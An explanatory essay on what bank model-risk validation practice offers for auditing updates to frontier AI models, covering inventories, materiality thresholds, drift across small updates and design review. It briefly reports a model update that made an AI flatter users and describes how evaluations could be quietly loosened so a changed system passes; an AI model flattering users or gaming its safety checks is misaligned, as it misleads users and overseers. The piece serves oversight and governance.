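# What bank model-risk validation offers for auditing frontier model updates

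## How banks validate models, and what a frontier model update is

Banks rely on quantitative models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, what a rarely traded bond is worth, or how much a trading desk could lose in a bad week. They lend, set prices and set aside capital based on these estimates. Validation means checking that a model performs as intended and finding its limits. US bank regulators published guidance on validation in 2000 and a much fuller version in 2011. Regulators in other countries, including the United Kingdom and Canada, have since written their own.

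Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have a similar job but much less settled practice to follow. They replace or adjust their models every few weeks. A model update is any change to a deployed AI system that can alter its behaviour, whether or not the developer has retrained the underlying model. Bank guidance does not bind these companies, but it contains detailed answers to questions they also face: who should check a changed model, with which tests, how often, and what should happen when a test fails.

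### A credit score as an example

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers mostly call SR 11-7, is the fullest statement of bank practice. It comes from the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It defines a model as a quantitative method that applies theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs may rest partly on expert judgement, but the output must be a number.

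A credit score is a simple case. With invented figures, a bank might predict default within a year from two facts about an applicant:

z = −4 + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past two years) + 2 × (share of card limit in use)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An applicant with one missed payment who uses half of the card limit gets z = −2.2 and a default probability of about 10%. Without the missed payment, the probability would be just under 5%. If the bank lends only to people below 8%, it would reject this applicant because of the missed payment.

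Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The score above would be wrong if the bank had estimated its weights on loans from a boom, when few people defaulted. Even a score that works well for credit cards would be misused if the bank applied it to loans for small firms. According to the 2011 guidance, model risk grows with a model's complexity, uncertainty about its inputs, and the breadth and consequences of its use. Several models can also fail together because they share data or an assumption.

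### The three elements of validation

Validation under SR 11-7 starts with conceptual soundness, which is whether a model's design, assumptions and data justify its intended use. For the credit score, a validator reads the developers' reasons for choosing these two variables and leaving out others, such as income, and checks whether the past borrowers in the data resemble the people who now apply. The validator also runs a sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly and watching the output. Raising card use from 50% to 60% of the limit moves the applicant above from 10% to 12%, which is plausible. A jump to 40% would suggest that the model is unstable. The guidance also recommends testing extreme inputs to find out where the model stops working.

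The second element, ongoing monitoring, begins when the model goes into use. It includes process verification, which checks that data, code and systems run the model as its developers designed it and as the bank approved it. For example, a well-designed score can still be wrong in production because a database records an unknown payment history as zero missed payments. Monitoring also includes benchmarking, which compares the model with an alternative, such as a credit bureau's score or a challenger model that the bank runs alongside the current one to test or replace it. The benchmark is also a prediction, so a gap does not show which of the two is wrong, and according to the guidance, close agreement can give false comfort. Banks should also track overrides, the cases in which a loan officer sets the model's answer aside. If overrides are common, or regularly turn out better than the model,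 the model probably needs work.

Outcomes analysis, the third element, compares a model's outputs with what happened. Suppose the bank lends to 1,000 people whom the score gives a 10% chance of default. About 100 should default. If defaults were independent, the count would fall between 81 and 119 about 19 times in 20, so 150 defaults would be strong evidence against the model. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, so the true range is wider, and the validator has to judge whether 150 defaults are due to a flaw in the model or to bad economic conditions that year.

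Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that compares a model's forecasts with later results not used to build the model. Under SR 11-7, testing on data held back from the original sample is useful but doesn't replace back-testing. How long back-testing takes depends on the forecast. Value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only on a stated share of days, such as 1 in 100, can be checked against a new result every trading day. A score that predicts default within one year takes a year to check. For slow cases, the guidance recommends early-warning measures (for a loan, this might be a missed first instalment) until the full test is possible.

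SR 11-7 describes a test for adjusted models called parallel outcomes analysis, in which the bank tests the original and adjusted models against the same real outcomes before making the switch. If the adjusted model does no better, everyone involved should expect further changes, or a redesign, before it replaces the original. A change large enough to require new validation, called a material change, should be validated before it goes live. If the bank cannot do the necessary validation first, usually for lack of data, it should tell the people who rely on the model and impose compensating controls, which are limits, adjustments or extra checks that allow for the weakness.

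These tests do little good if the people who run them cannot get a model changed. The guiding principle of the 2011 guidance is therefore "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the incentive, competence and influence to bring about changes. Validators whose bonuses depend on a launch have the wrong incentive, however able they are. For the same reason, validators should generally be people who neither built the model nor use it. The guidance also acknowledges that some model risk remains after good validation, and recommends limiting the model's use and supplementing it with a second source of information.

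### Where the guidance stands

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), its Bulletin 2026-13, adopts the same guidance and rescinds several older documents, including a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models. The new text is about a dozen pages long, down from 21. It keeps effective challenge, conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring, but drops much of the detail, including parallel outcomes analysis and the passages on overrides. The 2011 text therefore remains the better description of what validators do.

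| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn input data into quantitative estimates | Complex quantitative methods only; simple arithmetic and rule-based software fall outside |
| Which banks | All banks under the two agencies, in proportion to their size and model use | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Harm in view | Financial loss, poor decisions, damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
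| How often to review | Each model at least once a year, with full validation at some fixed interval as good practice | No fixed interval |
| Force | Guidance that all banks should make their policies consistent with | No enforceable standards; non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope (footnote 3) |

The loss of the yearly review may matter less for AI than it seems, because SR 26-2 bases the timing of validation on several factors, including a model's purpose and the frequency and scope of changes to it. A bank with a stable model can read this as permission to wait, but if a system changes every month, the same factors would favor checking it more than once a year. The OCC had already begun to move away from annual validation in 2025, when it told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models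 every year.

The two documents are closer in legal force than the table may suggest, because neither is a regulation. American Banker's commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and infers that it carried full supervisory weight despite being labeled guidance. The finding is weak support for that conclusion, because the act concerns which agency documents must go to Congress for possible disapproval, and it defines a rule broadly. But examiners treated SR 11-7 as the standard for fifteen years, and a footnote in SR 26-2 still allows for supervisory action where poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

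Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". (Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI takes actions, such as sending a payment or editing a file.) Other AI remains in scope, so the guidance covers a machine-learning model that predicts default but not a generative chatbot that explains the refusal to the customer. A bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for anything outside the scope. One change in the main text would have suited the excluded systems quite well. When theory gives a validator little to examine, SR 26-2 allows conceptual soundness to rest on interpretability measures, which try to show what drives a model's output, or on benchmarking against other models.

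In its April bulletin, the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". CRA (2026), a consultancy, still described it as planned in July, and it does not seem to have been published by early December 2026. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the umbrella group of state supervisors, whose members oversee about 79% of US banks, had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use. Days later, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general were urging Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance.

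On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduces a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. Following an executive order of autumn 2026, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law had until then called artificial intelligence, together with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore includes a bank's ordinary fraud detector, whereas in AI research superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human. The framework has sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit, and is meant mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

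The OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks. The OCC does not even expect them to assess their own AI against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework gives examiners a way to rank uses of AI by what could go wrong, with less regard for how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Validation comes under model risk management, one of the framework's sixteen components. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), reports that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for AI. It adds that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence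 of the work to a system's rate of change, its non-determinism and reliance on models that a vendor updates continuously. These are good reasons to change the scope and frequency, but it is harder to see why a fast-changing system should need reviewers who are less independent. The mention of independence may only allow for checks that run automatically between reviews.

The United Kingdom's Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank supervisor within the Bank of England, took a different approach in its supervisory statement SS1/23, published in May 2023 and in effect a year later. The statement sets out five principles, including one on independent validation, for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model covers qualitative outputs as well as numbers, so it can include a system that writes text. The statement also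 asks banks to consider applying the same controls to important rule-based methods, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

Canada's federal financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, issued the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it comes into force on 1 May 2027. It applies to banks, insurers and trust companies, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. A bank that operates in both Toronto and New York will then have to include a chatbot in its model risk programme in Canada, while US federal guidance leaves the choice of controls for the same chatbot to the bank.

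### The parts of a frontier model

All of these documents treat a model as one identifiable thing that a bank can list, test and approve. An AI product, however, has several parts, and its developer can change most of them separately.

The core of a frontier model is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer first sets the weights in pretraining. The network receives enormous amounts of text, often with images and other data, and at each step predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. If it assigns probability p to the token that comes next, its error at that step is −log p, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. The pretrained network can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

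Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, shapes how the model responds and acts. Developers commonly begin with examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to one request, each answer receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from an ordinary program, such as a set of tests for code. Such a program can't test for tact or good judgement, so developers often use a reward model, which is another model that scores outputs during post-training.

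One common way to build a reward model starts from pairs of answers and people's choices between them. The reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and training fits these scores so that

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the same logistic function used in the credit score. If A scores 2.2 points above B, the model predicts that about nine people in ten will prefer A. A reward model takes in data and outputs a number, so it comes closer to the 2011 definition of a bank model than the chatbot it helps train does.

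Users always deal with the weights as part of a larger system. The system prompt is text that the developer, or a business customer, places before every conversation, with standing instructions on tone, subjects and limits. Tools let the model act outside the conversation, for example by searching the web, running code or reading a user's email. Filters are separate programs, often small models, that check requests and answers and block some of them. Serving code runs the whole system on the developer's machines. It spreads the calculation over many chips, sets how precisely each number is stored, picks the next token from the network's output probabilities, and may route easy requests to a cheaper model.

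| Part | Example of an update | New weights in the main model? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A new base model, trained on more recent data | Yes |
| Post-training | More practice at long programming tasks | Yes |
| Reward model | Fresh human preferences, with less credit for flattery | Only after another round of post-training |
| System prompt | One added sentence about medical questions | No |
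| Tools | Permission to send email as well as read it | No |
| Filters | A lower threshold for blocking questions about pathogens | No |
| Serving code | Less precise numbers, to save memory | No, though stored values may be rounded |

A developer can often reach the same goal by changing different parts of the system, with different side effects. To get shorter answers, for example, it could add a line to the system prompt, which takes minutes and is easy to reverse. It could cap the length of answers in the serving code, but some would then stop mid-sentence. Or it could retrain the reward model to favour brevity and run post-training again, which might work best but might also teach the model to leave out warnings because they add length. A validator would have to look for a different fault in each case, even though users would notice much the same change.

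The credit score has rough counterparts to some of these parts. The 8% cut-off is separate from the formula, as a filter is separate from the weights, and the database that supplies the payment history is part of the bank's equivalent of serving code. But a validator can read and dispute each of the score's three numbers, which is not feasible with a frontier model's billions of weights. Users can also find new purposes for a frontier model, whereas the score has only one. And because serving code usually picks each token partly at random, a frontier model can answer the same question well one day and badly the next without any update.

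### The dispute over whether bank practice suits AI

Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, believes that supervisors can start with what they have. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) pointed out that federal guidance had stopped short of rules for AI, but that examiners already had some tools for making sure these systems operate safely. The Consumer Bankers Association, which lobbies for banks, broadly agrees. In *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, it says that model risk management covers the right basic questions about generative and agentic AI, such as how a model works, how a bank tests and monitors it, and who is accountable, but that the practice will have to adapt. Examiners are already acting on this view to some extent. Quartz (2026) reported in June that, without a rulebook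 for AI, they were stretching their existing tools to cover it and asking banks which staff could step in when a system fails. This shows that the tools are usable, but not that they catch faulty models.

The doubts about this view concern pace and predictability. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, noted that regulators themselves had signalled that generative and agentic AI progress too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but argued that this does not excuse banks from facing the risks. The commentary in American Banker criticizes the old framework itself. It argues that SR 11-7 dates from a time of deterministic statistical models, that applying it rigidly to large language models was slowing careful deployment, and that the OCC was right to stop. It also expresses concern that nothing has replaced the framework. The Federal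 Reserve has not settled the matter either. In a speech on 1 May 2026, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, was still asking which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI.

Frequent updates are also a serious problem for validation. A developer that updates a model every four weeks ships thirteen versions between yearly reviews. If an outcome takes a year to emerge, as with the credit score, users are already on the thirteenth version when results for the first arrive. SR 11-7 did not rely on scheduled reviews alone, and called for new validation whenever a model changed materially. The difficulty is therefore more practical than one of principle. If most of the thirteen updates count as material, someone has to pay for close to thirteen validations a year and complete each within days.

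The complaint about determinism seems weaker, because a validator can ask a model the same question a thousand times and report how often it fails. Bank validators already work with rates and ranges, as in the count of defaults above. The commentary also warns that AI agents work in networks, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input and errors spread. The 2011 guidance already called for testing how a model's results affect other models that use them as inputs. The same idea applies to agents, though the testing is much harder than for a chain of pricing models.

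Nearly all of this argument concerns banks that use AI, most of which buy it from someone else and cannot inspect it. A frontier developer is better placed in some ways, because it has the weights, the training records and the previous version. It can also run the old and new models side by side on the same requests, which takes only computing time. If the model is very heavily used, the developer can learn within hours that a new version refuses too often or breaks a tool, which is closer to the daily feedback of VaR than to the slow feedback of a loan. But the developer is worse placed to know whether an answer was right. A bank always learns eventually whether a borrower has paid, whereas a developer will usually never hear that its chatbot gave someone bad advice about a medicine or a contract.

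## Recording versions and deciding which changes need a new validation

Before checking an update, a validator has to know what has changed. Banks keep this information in a model inventory, a central register of their models. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from OSFI, Canada's federal financial supervisor, lists the minimum contents. For each model, the bank records an identifier, a description, a risk rating, an owner, a developer and whether it came from a vendor. For models with more than negligible risk, it also records the version, the date it went live, who reviewed and approved it, its data sources, the other models it depends on, its approved uses and known limits, and the dates of its last and next reviews. Retired models stay in the inventory for a time, and the bank keeps the models themselves as benchmarks or fallbacks.

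A version number is enough to identify a whole credit-scoring model, which may be three weights and a cut-off. The name of an AI product identifies much less, because the developer can change the product's parts separately. A useful inventory entry for a frontier system would need to cover each part.

| Part | What the entry would record |
|---|---|
| Weights | Version, parent version, and a hash (a short code computed from the file, which changes if any number in the file does) |
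| Reward model | Version of each reward model used in post-training, and the preference data behind it |
| System prompt | Full text for each product, with the date of every edit |
| Tools | Each tool, and what it can read, alter or spend |
| Filters | Version and blocking threshold of each filter |
| Serving configuration | Numerical precision, rules for picking tokens, routing to cheaper models |
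| Permitted uses | Intended uses, excluded uses, and customers with different limits |
| Validation | The last fully validated combination, its results, and the version of the tests |

The combinations of components matter as much as the components themselves. A developer with three sets of weights in service, four system prompts, five sets of tools, two filter settings and three serving configurations could run 360 different systems. The developer can't fully validate all of them, but it can record which ones reach users.

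The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act, offers some help in choosing which versions to assess. The relevant text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, treats versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as versions of one model. It directs risk assessment to the most advanced versions, including those with few or no safeguards, and to versions in wide use. This selection seems sensible, though it could miss an older model with few users that one customer has connected to something important.

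Under the OCC's November framework for examiners, the record would also include the limits on what a system may do. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document who can invoke an AI system, including other software, which data the system can reach, and when a person must review its actions or suspend it. The bank may do this before deployment and again after a material change.

### Ranking models by exposure and purpose

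Banks can't examine every model with equal care, so they rank them by risk. Principle 1 of the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), the UK statement on model risk, treats identifying models and classifying their risk as one task. Under E-23, the rating depends partly on quantities, such as the size and growth of the model's portfolio, and partly on judgements about the model's purpose, complexity, autonomy, data and effect on customers. A credit-scoring model used for €20 billion of mortgages would rank above the same model used for €20 million of store cards. The rating determines how often and how deeply the bank reviews the model, and how senior the person who approves it must be.

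E-23 bases the rating on inherent risk, the risk before any controls. For a frontier model, this would mean rating the system as if its filters did not work. This is strict, but it stops a developer from using an untested filter to justify a lighter review of the model.

Purpose is a harder criterion to apply to frontier models, because users find new purposes for them. The factors in the OCC's framework suit these models better, because they include how much authority a person delegates to the system, whether its actions are reversible, and what it has permission to do. The same weights could therefore have different ratings in different products.

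Scale limits how much a developer can achieve by ranking its products by risk. If a product answers a billion requests a day, a failure that occurs once in a million requests occurs a thousand times a day, so a developer's main products would probably all end up in the top tier. If every update to them required a full validation, the validators could not keep up. The developer therefore also has to rank the changes.

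### How European rules sort changes

EU banks may, with permission, use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against loans. The models are used to calculate risk-weighted exposure amounts, in which riskier loans count for more. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans with an average weight of 40%. Its risk-weighted amount is €40 billion, and at a minimum ratio of 8% it needs €3.2 billion of capital. A new model that lowers the risk-weighted amount by 15% would free €480 million of capital, so the bank has a financial reason to prefer it, whether or not it is more accurate.

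*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes to these models into three categories. It classifies some changes using lists of specific changes and others using numerical thresholds.

| Category | What the bank must do | Numerical threshold for credit models |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Obtain the supervisor's permission first | Weighted amounts fall by 1.5% or more for the whole group, or by 15% or more for the loans the model covers |
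| Notice before the change | Tell the supervisor at least two months ahead | Weighted amounts fall by 5% or more for the loans the model covers |
| Notice after the change | Tell the supervisor at least once a year | None; this category takes all other changes |

The bank calculates the effect using the same loans at the same date, so that changes in the size of its lending cannot hide the model's effect. It may not split one material change into several smaller ones, and if in doubt it must choose the higher category. An application for a material change includes the report of the independent review and the current and previous version numbers.

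For credit models, only a fall in the weighted amounts triggers a threshold. For market-risk models, the regulation counts movements in both directions. A change is material if it moves a relevant risk number by at least 1% on the first day of testing and then, within at most 15 business days, moves that number by 10% or the bank's combined total by 5%. A newer rule covers the EU's "alternative internal models" for market risk. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on RTS specifying the conditions for assessing the materiality* (2025), banks need approval for material changes to these models and must give four weeks' notice of other changes.

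Counting changes in both directions suits frontier models better, because a rise in refusals could mean that a model has become safer or that it now refuses ordinary medical questions. A validator would want to know which.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, concluded after a decade with the regulation that too many changes counted as material. In March 2026 the EBA reported in its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) that the volume of applications had strained supervisors and delayed model improvements. The draft keeps the credit thresholds but moves many listed changes, such as adding a risk factor or improving data quality, out of the material category unless they have a large effect. The draft still needed the Commission's endorsement.

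Some changes would remain material even if they barely altered the model's results for the current portfolio. Examples include training the model to predict outside ratings instead of the bank's own default records, and replacing a simple linear model with a neural network. Such changes affect how people can interpret and challenge the model. A comparable list for frontier systems might include a new base model, a new kind of reward signal, a tool that can take irreversible actions, and the removal of a filter.

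The delay that the EBA complains about is a serious problem for AI developers too. If a developer had to complete a full validation before fixing a newly discovered way around a safeguard, the weakness would stay open in the meantime. The developer would probably do better to release the fix with compensating controls and complete the validation afterwards, provided someone sets a deadline and checks that the validation happens.

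The draft also tightens the rule against splitting a large change into smaller ones. Modifications of the same kind count as one change, and so do modifications of different kinds made at the same time. However, opposite effects can cancel out when modifications are counted together. If one modification lowers the weighted amounts by 14% of their original level and another raises them by 12%, the combined fall is only 2%, below even the 5% threshold. An AI update could have the same problem if the model refused fewer harmless questions about chemistry and more harmless questions about law, leaving the total refusal rate unchanged. Developers should therefore apply thresholds to each kind of behaviour separately.

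### Models that keep learning

All of this assumes that someone decides to make a change, but some bank models adjust themselves as new data arrive. Firms asked the Canadian supervisor, OSFI, how they could approve changes to a model that changes continually. In the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23*, OSFI answered that each firm should set its own test for when such a model has become materially different. The guideline itself calls more generally for criteria for material modifications and for ways to handle models that reset their own parameters, but gives no numbers.

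This flexibility is reasonable, since no single threshold would suit both a fraud detector and a mortgage score. But it lets a firm that wants to avoid a validation decide when one is necessary. The firm's criteria will constrain it only if it sets them before seeing the results and someone outside the development team can object to them.

Most frontier models do not change their weights while serving users, but their developers update them so often that they pose a similar practical problem to models that do. To customers, a hosted model may seem to change by itself. In the letter, the supervisor declined firms' request for a grace period to validate vendors' updates after deployment, though it allows exceptions for limited and specific uses.

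### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

A small change can matter a great deal if it affects how a firm measures its risk. In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank changed an assumption about deposits in its interest-rate model. The bank failed eleven months later, on 10 March 2023, when its parent company had about $212 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve examined the model change in its April 2023 review, chiefly in *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

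The model estimated the economic value of equity (EVE), which is the present value of a bank's assets minus the present value of its liabilities. The bank had limits on how far EVE could fall if interest rates rose. The estimate depended on duration, which measures sensitivity to interest rates. An asset or liability with a duration of 5 loses about 5% of its value when rates rise by one percentage point. A bank can calculate the duration of an ordinary bond from its payments, but customers can withdraw most deposits whenever they like, so the bank has to assume how long the money will stay.

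With invented figures, suppose a bank has assets of 100 with a duration of 5, and deposits of 90 with an assumed duration of 2. Its EVE is 10. If rates rise by one point,

change in EVE ≈ −(100 × 5%) + (90 × 2%) = −3.2

This is a fall of 32%, which would breach a limit of 25%. If the bank now assumes that deposits have a duration of 3.5, the second term becomes 3.15 and EVE falls by 18.5%, which is within the limit. The bank's actual bonds and deposits have not changed.

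Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind in April 2022, when it lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the bank had breached its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017. It based the longer duration on a consultant's study and in-house analysis, but the reviewers found this support poor because the deposits had grown recently, there was little historical data, the customers were unusual, and rapidly rising rates tend to shorten deposit duration. The bank did not back-test its interest-rate models. It had discussed the plan with supervisors in January 2022, when the proposed duration already conflicted with its actual experience, but the supervisors recorded no concern.

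EVE breached the limits again after the bank removed hedges that protected it against rising rates and customers moved money into accounts that paid interest. Bloomberg Law reported that the bank then dropped the EVE figures without explanation from its last annual report, filed two weeks before it collapsed.

The new assumption did not cause the failure by itself. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank had neglected its interest-rate risk for years. But the case is good evidence that a firm should be especially suspicious of a change that turns a failing result into a passing one. JPMorgan's new VaR model in 2012 also lowered a reported risk that was over its limit.

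An AI developer could do the same by replacing the program that grades a safety test, dropping the hardest questions, or raising the number of failures it accepts. None of these changes alters the model, so an inventory that tracked only weights and prompts would miss them. The EBA's draft has a useful rule for such cases. A bank must give notice before it makes validation clearly more lenient, for example by removing a test without replacing it or by lowering a pass mark, but it can report stricter validation afterwards.

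### What triggers a new evaluation of a frontier model

Under the EU code, developers carry out lighter evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points they define and justify. The code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power used to answer requests, or what the model can do in its environment, such as which tools it has. They must do a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and again if they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further post-training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model. This is close to the bank rule that a material change needs validation before it goes live. The code also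 requires an updated report on a developer's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, focuses more on disclosure than testing. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, and must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. As with E-23, the firm writes the definition, but under SB 53 the public can read it. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach.

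The companies' own frameworks have used more specific triggers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered every new frontier model released outside the company, smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and deployment changes, such as significant new features, that made earlier safety reports inapplicable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last model to undergo one, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised these documents.

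The two older sets of triggers had an advantage over the EU's bank thresholds because they counted the improvements made since an earlier evaluation. But they measured inputs, such as compute and months of work, rather than the model's behavior, which is what matters. Nearly all the AI triggers are also designed for catastrophic risks and gains in capability. They would be poor at catching a change like OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users without making it more capable. To catch ordinary failures as well, a developer needs triggers closer to a bank's, based on measured changes in outputs.

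### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

It would be convenient to sort updates by how many weights have moved, and how far. But this says little about behaviour. Take a very small network with one input x and two internal units, where f is a fixed function:

output = v₁ × f(w₁x) + v₂ × f(w₂x)

Let w₁ = 1, v₁ = 2, w₂ = 4 and v₂ = −1. If the two units swap places, all four weights change, but the output stays the same for every input because only the order of the two terms has changed. Large networks have a huge number of such equivalent arrangements.

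Conversely, a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. For a small update, the change in an output is roughly the sum of each weight's change multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that weight. The effects of scattered changes, such as those from rounding, tend to cancel out, but post-training selects changes that push behaviour in a particular direction, so their effects tend to add up. Even a tiny effect can matter when two answers are almost equally likely. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 49.9% and "no" 50.1%, and the serving code always picks the likelier word. A shift of 0.2 percentage points from "no" to "yes" would reverse the answer, and the explanation generated after it would probably support the new answer.

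The size of a prompt edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Reordering a thousand words of instructions may change very little, while deleting "not" from one sentence can reverse a rule. Small effects add up when an agent takes many steps. If an agent makes a fatal mistake on 0.1% of steps, and the mistakes are independent, it will fail about 18% of 200-step tasks. At 0.2%, it will fail about 33%.

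A developer should run at least a short set of behavioural tests on every update, including one-line edits, and use the results to help decide whether a full validation is necessary. Larger changes still call for more caution. A new base model should always count as material, because its behaviour could have changed in ways that a short test would miss.

### Small changes that add up

Even a good behavioural test can let a system deteriorate if it only compares each version with the one before. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests, and full validation is necessary when an update worsens the failure rate by 5% of its previous value. Twelve monthly updates each worsen it by 2%. None of them triggers the threshold, but

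1.02¹² ≈ 1.27

so the failure rate is about 27% worse after a year. The remedy is to compare each update with the last fully validated version as well.

| Update | Failures per 10,000 requests | Change from previous version | Change from last validated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 102.0 | +2% | +2.0% |
| 2 | 104.0 | +2% | +4.0% |
| 3 | 106.1 | +2% | +6.1% |
| 6 | 112.6 | +2% | +12.6% |
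| 12 | 126.8 | +2% | +26.8% |

With this comparison, the third update triggers a full validation. The model becomes the new baseline only if it passes. If a failed validation also reset the baseline, the developer could clear the accumulated damage just by holding one.

The longer comparison also makes deterioration easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.02% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 3.9 million requests for each version. To detect the rise from 1% to 1.27%, the tester would need about 24,000. Detecting the rise at the third update would take roughly 430,000, so a developer with a small test set might still notice the problem several months late.

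The EU regulation only partly deals with accumulation. Its ban on splitting covers only pieces of a single change, so a bank could make twelve unrelated changes that each lower its weighted amounts by 4%. None would reach the 5% threshold, but together they would lower the total by about 39%. The PRA's *Solvency II* (2018), a supervisory statement for UK insurers that has since been withdrawn, dealt with accumulation more directly. It recognised a "major change triggered by an accumulation of minor changes", for which an insurer needed approval.

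The count started again whenever an insurer applied for a major change, and the PRA's *Solvency II* (2017) proposed an additional reset every year. The yearly reset would have saved work for insurers whose models changed little, but it would also have allowed slow drift. With a threshold of 5%, a model could worsen by 4% every year without triggering it and be 22% worse after five years. For AI systems, it seems safer to reset the count only after a successful full validation. Even then, successive validations could each accept a slightly worse model, so the developer also needs a fixed maximum failure rate.

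Comparing each update with the previous version is still useful. If updates cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.7% and the next one raises it to 0.9%, the new version fails less often than the validated baseline but 29% more often than the version users had before.

Both comparisons require old versions that still run. The developer has to keep the weights together with the matching prompt, filters, tools and serving code, ideally along with recorded responses from outside services such as web search. Otherwise, a later test of the "old" system may combine the old weights with newer components or outside responses, which would change the baseline.

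## Reviewing the design, the training data and the evidence behind them

When a bank decides that a changed model needs a new validation, the validator usually starts by reviewing the documents to judge whether the model is conceptually sound. This review is especially valuable for a model whose forecasts take years to check, because it can find faults before they cause losses.

### What a bank validator looks for

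Developers supply most of the evidence. Under the 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC, they should state the model's purpose, explain its theory and data, compare it with alternative approaches and describe its limits. Someone who has never seen the model should be able to understand it from the documents. In its 2021 handbook for examiners, the OCC added that sound documentation typically includes a log of changes and the reasons for each performance threshold.

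The validator then looks for weak points in the developers' reasons. The guidance expects developers to identify and justify every proxy. In the credit score described earlier, card use is a proxy for financial strain, which the bank cannot observe directly. A validator might object that some people put all their spending on a card and pay it off each month, so heavy use is not a sign of strain for them. The validator would also ask which borrowers are in the data. If the bank built the score on salaried borrowers, it has little evidence about the self-employed.

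Changing one input at a time can miss interactions, so validators also change several together. For example, the score gives a default probability of about 5% for an applicant who has missed no payments and uses half of the card limit. One missed payment would raise the probability to 10%, as would using 90% of the limit. Both together would raise it to 20%, more than the 15% expected from adding the two increases. The formula produces this result whether or not real borrowers behave that way, so the validator should check how often past borrowers with both problems defaulted.

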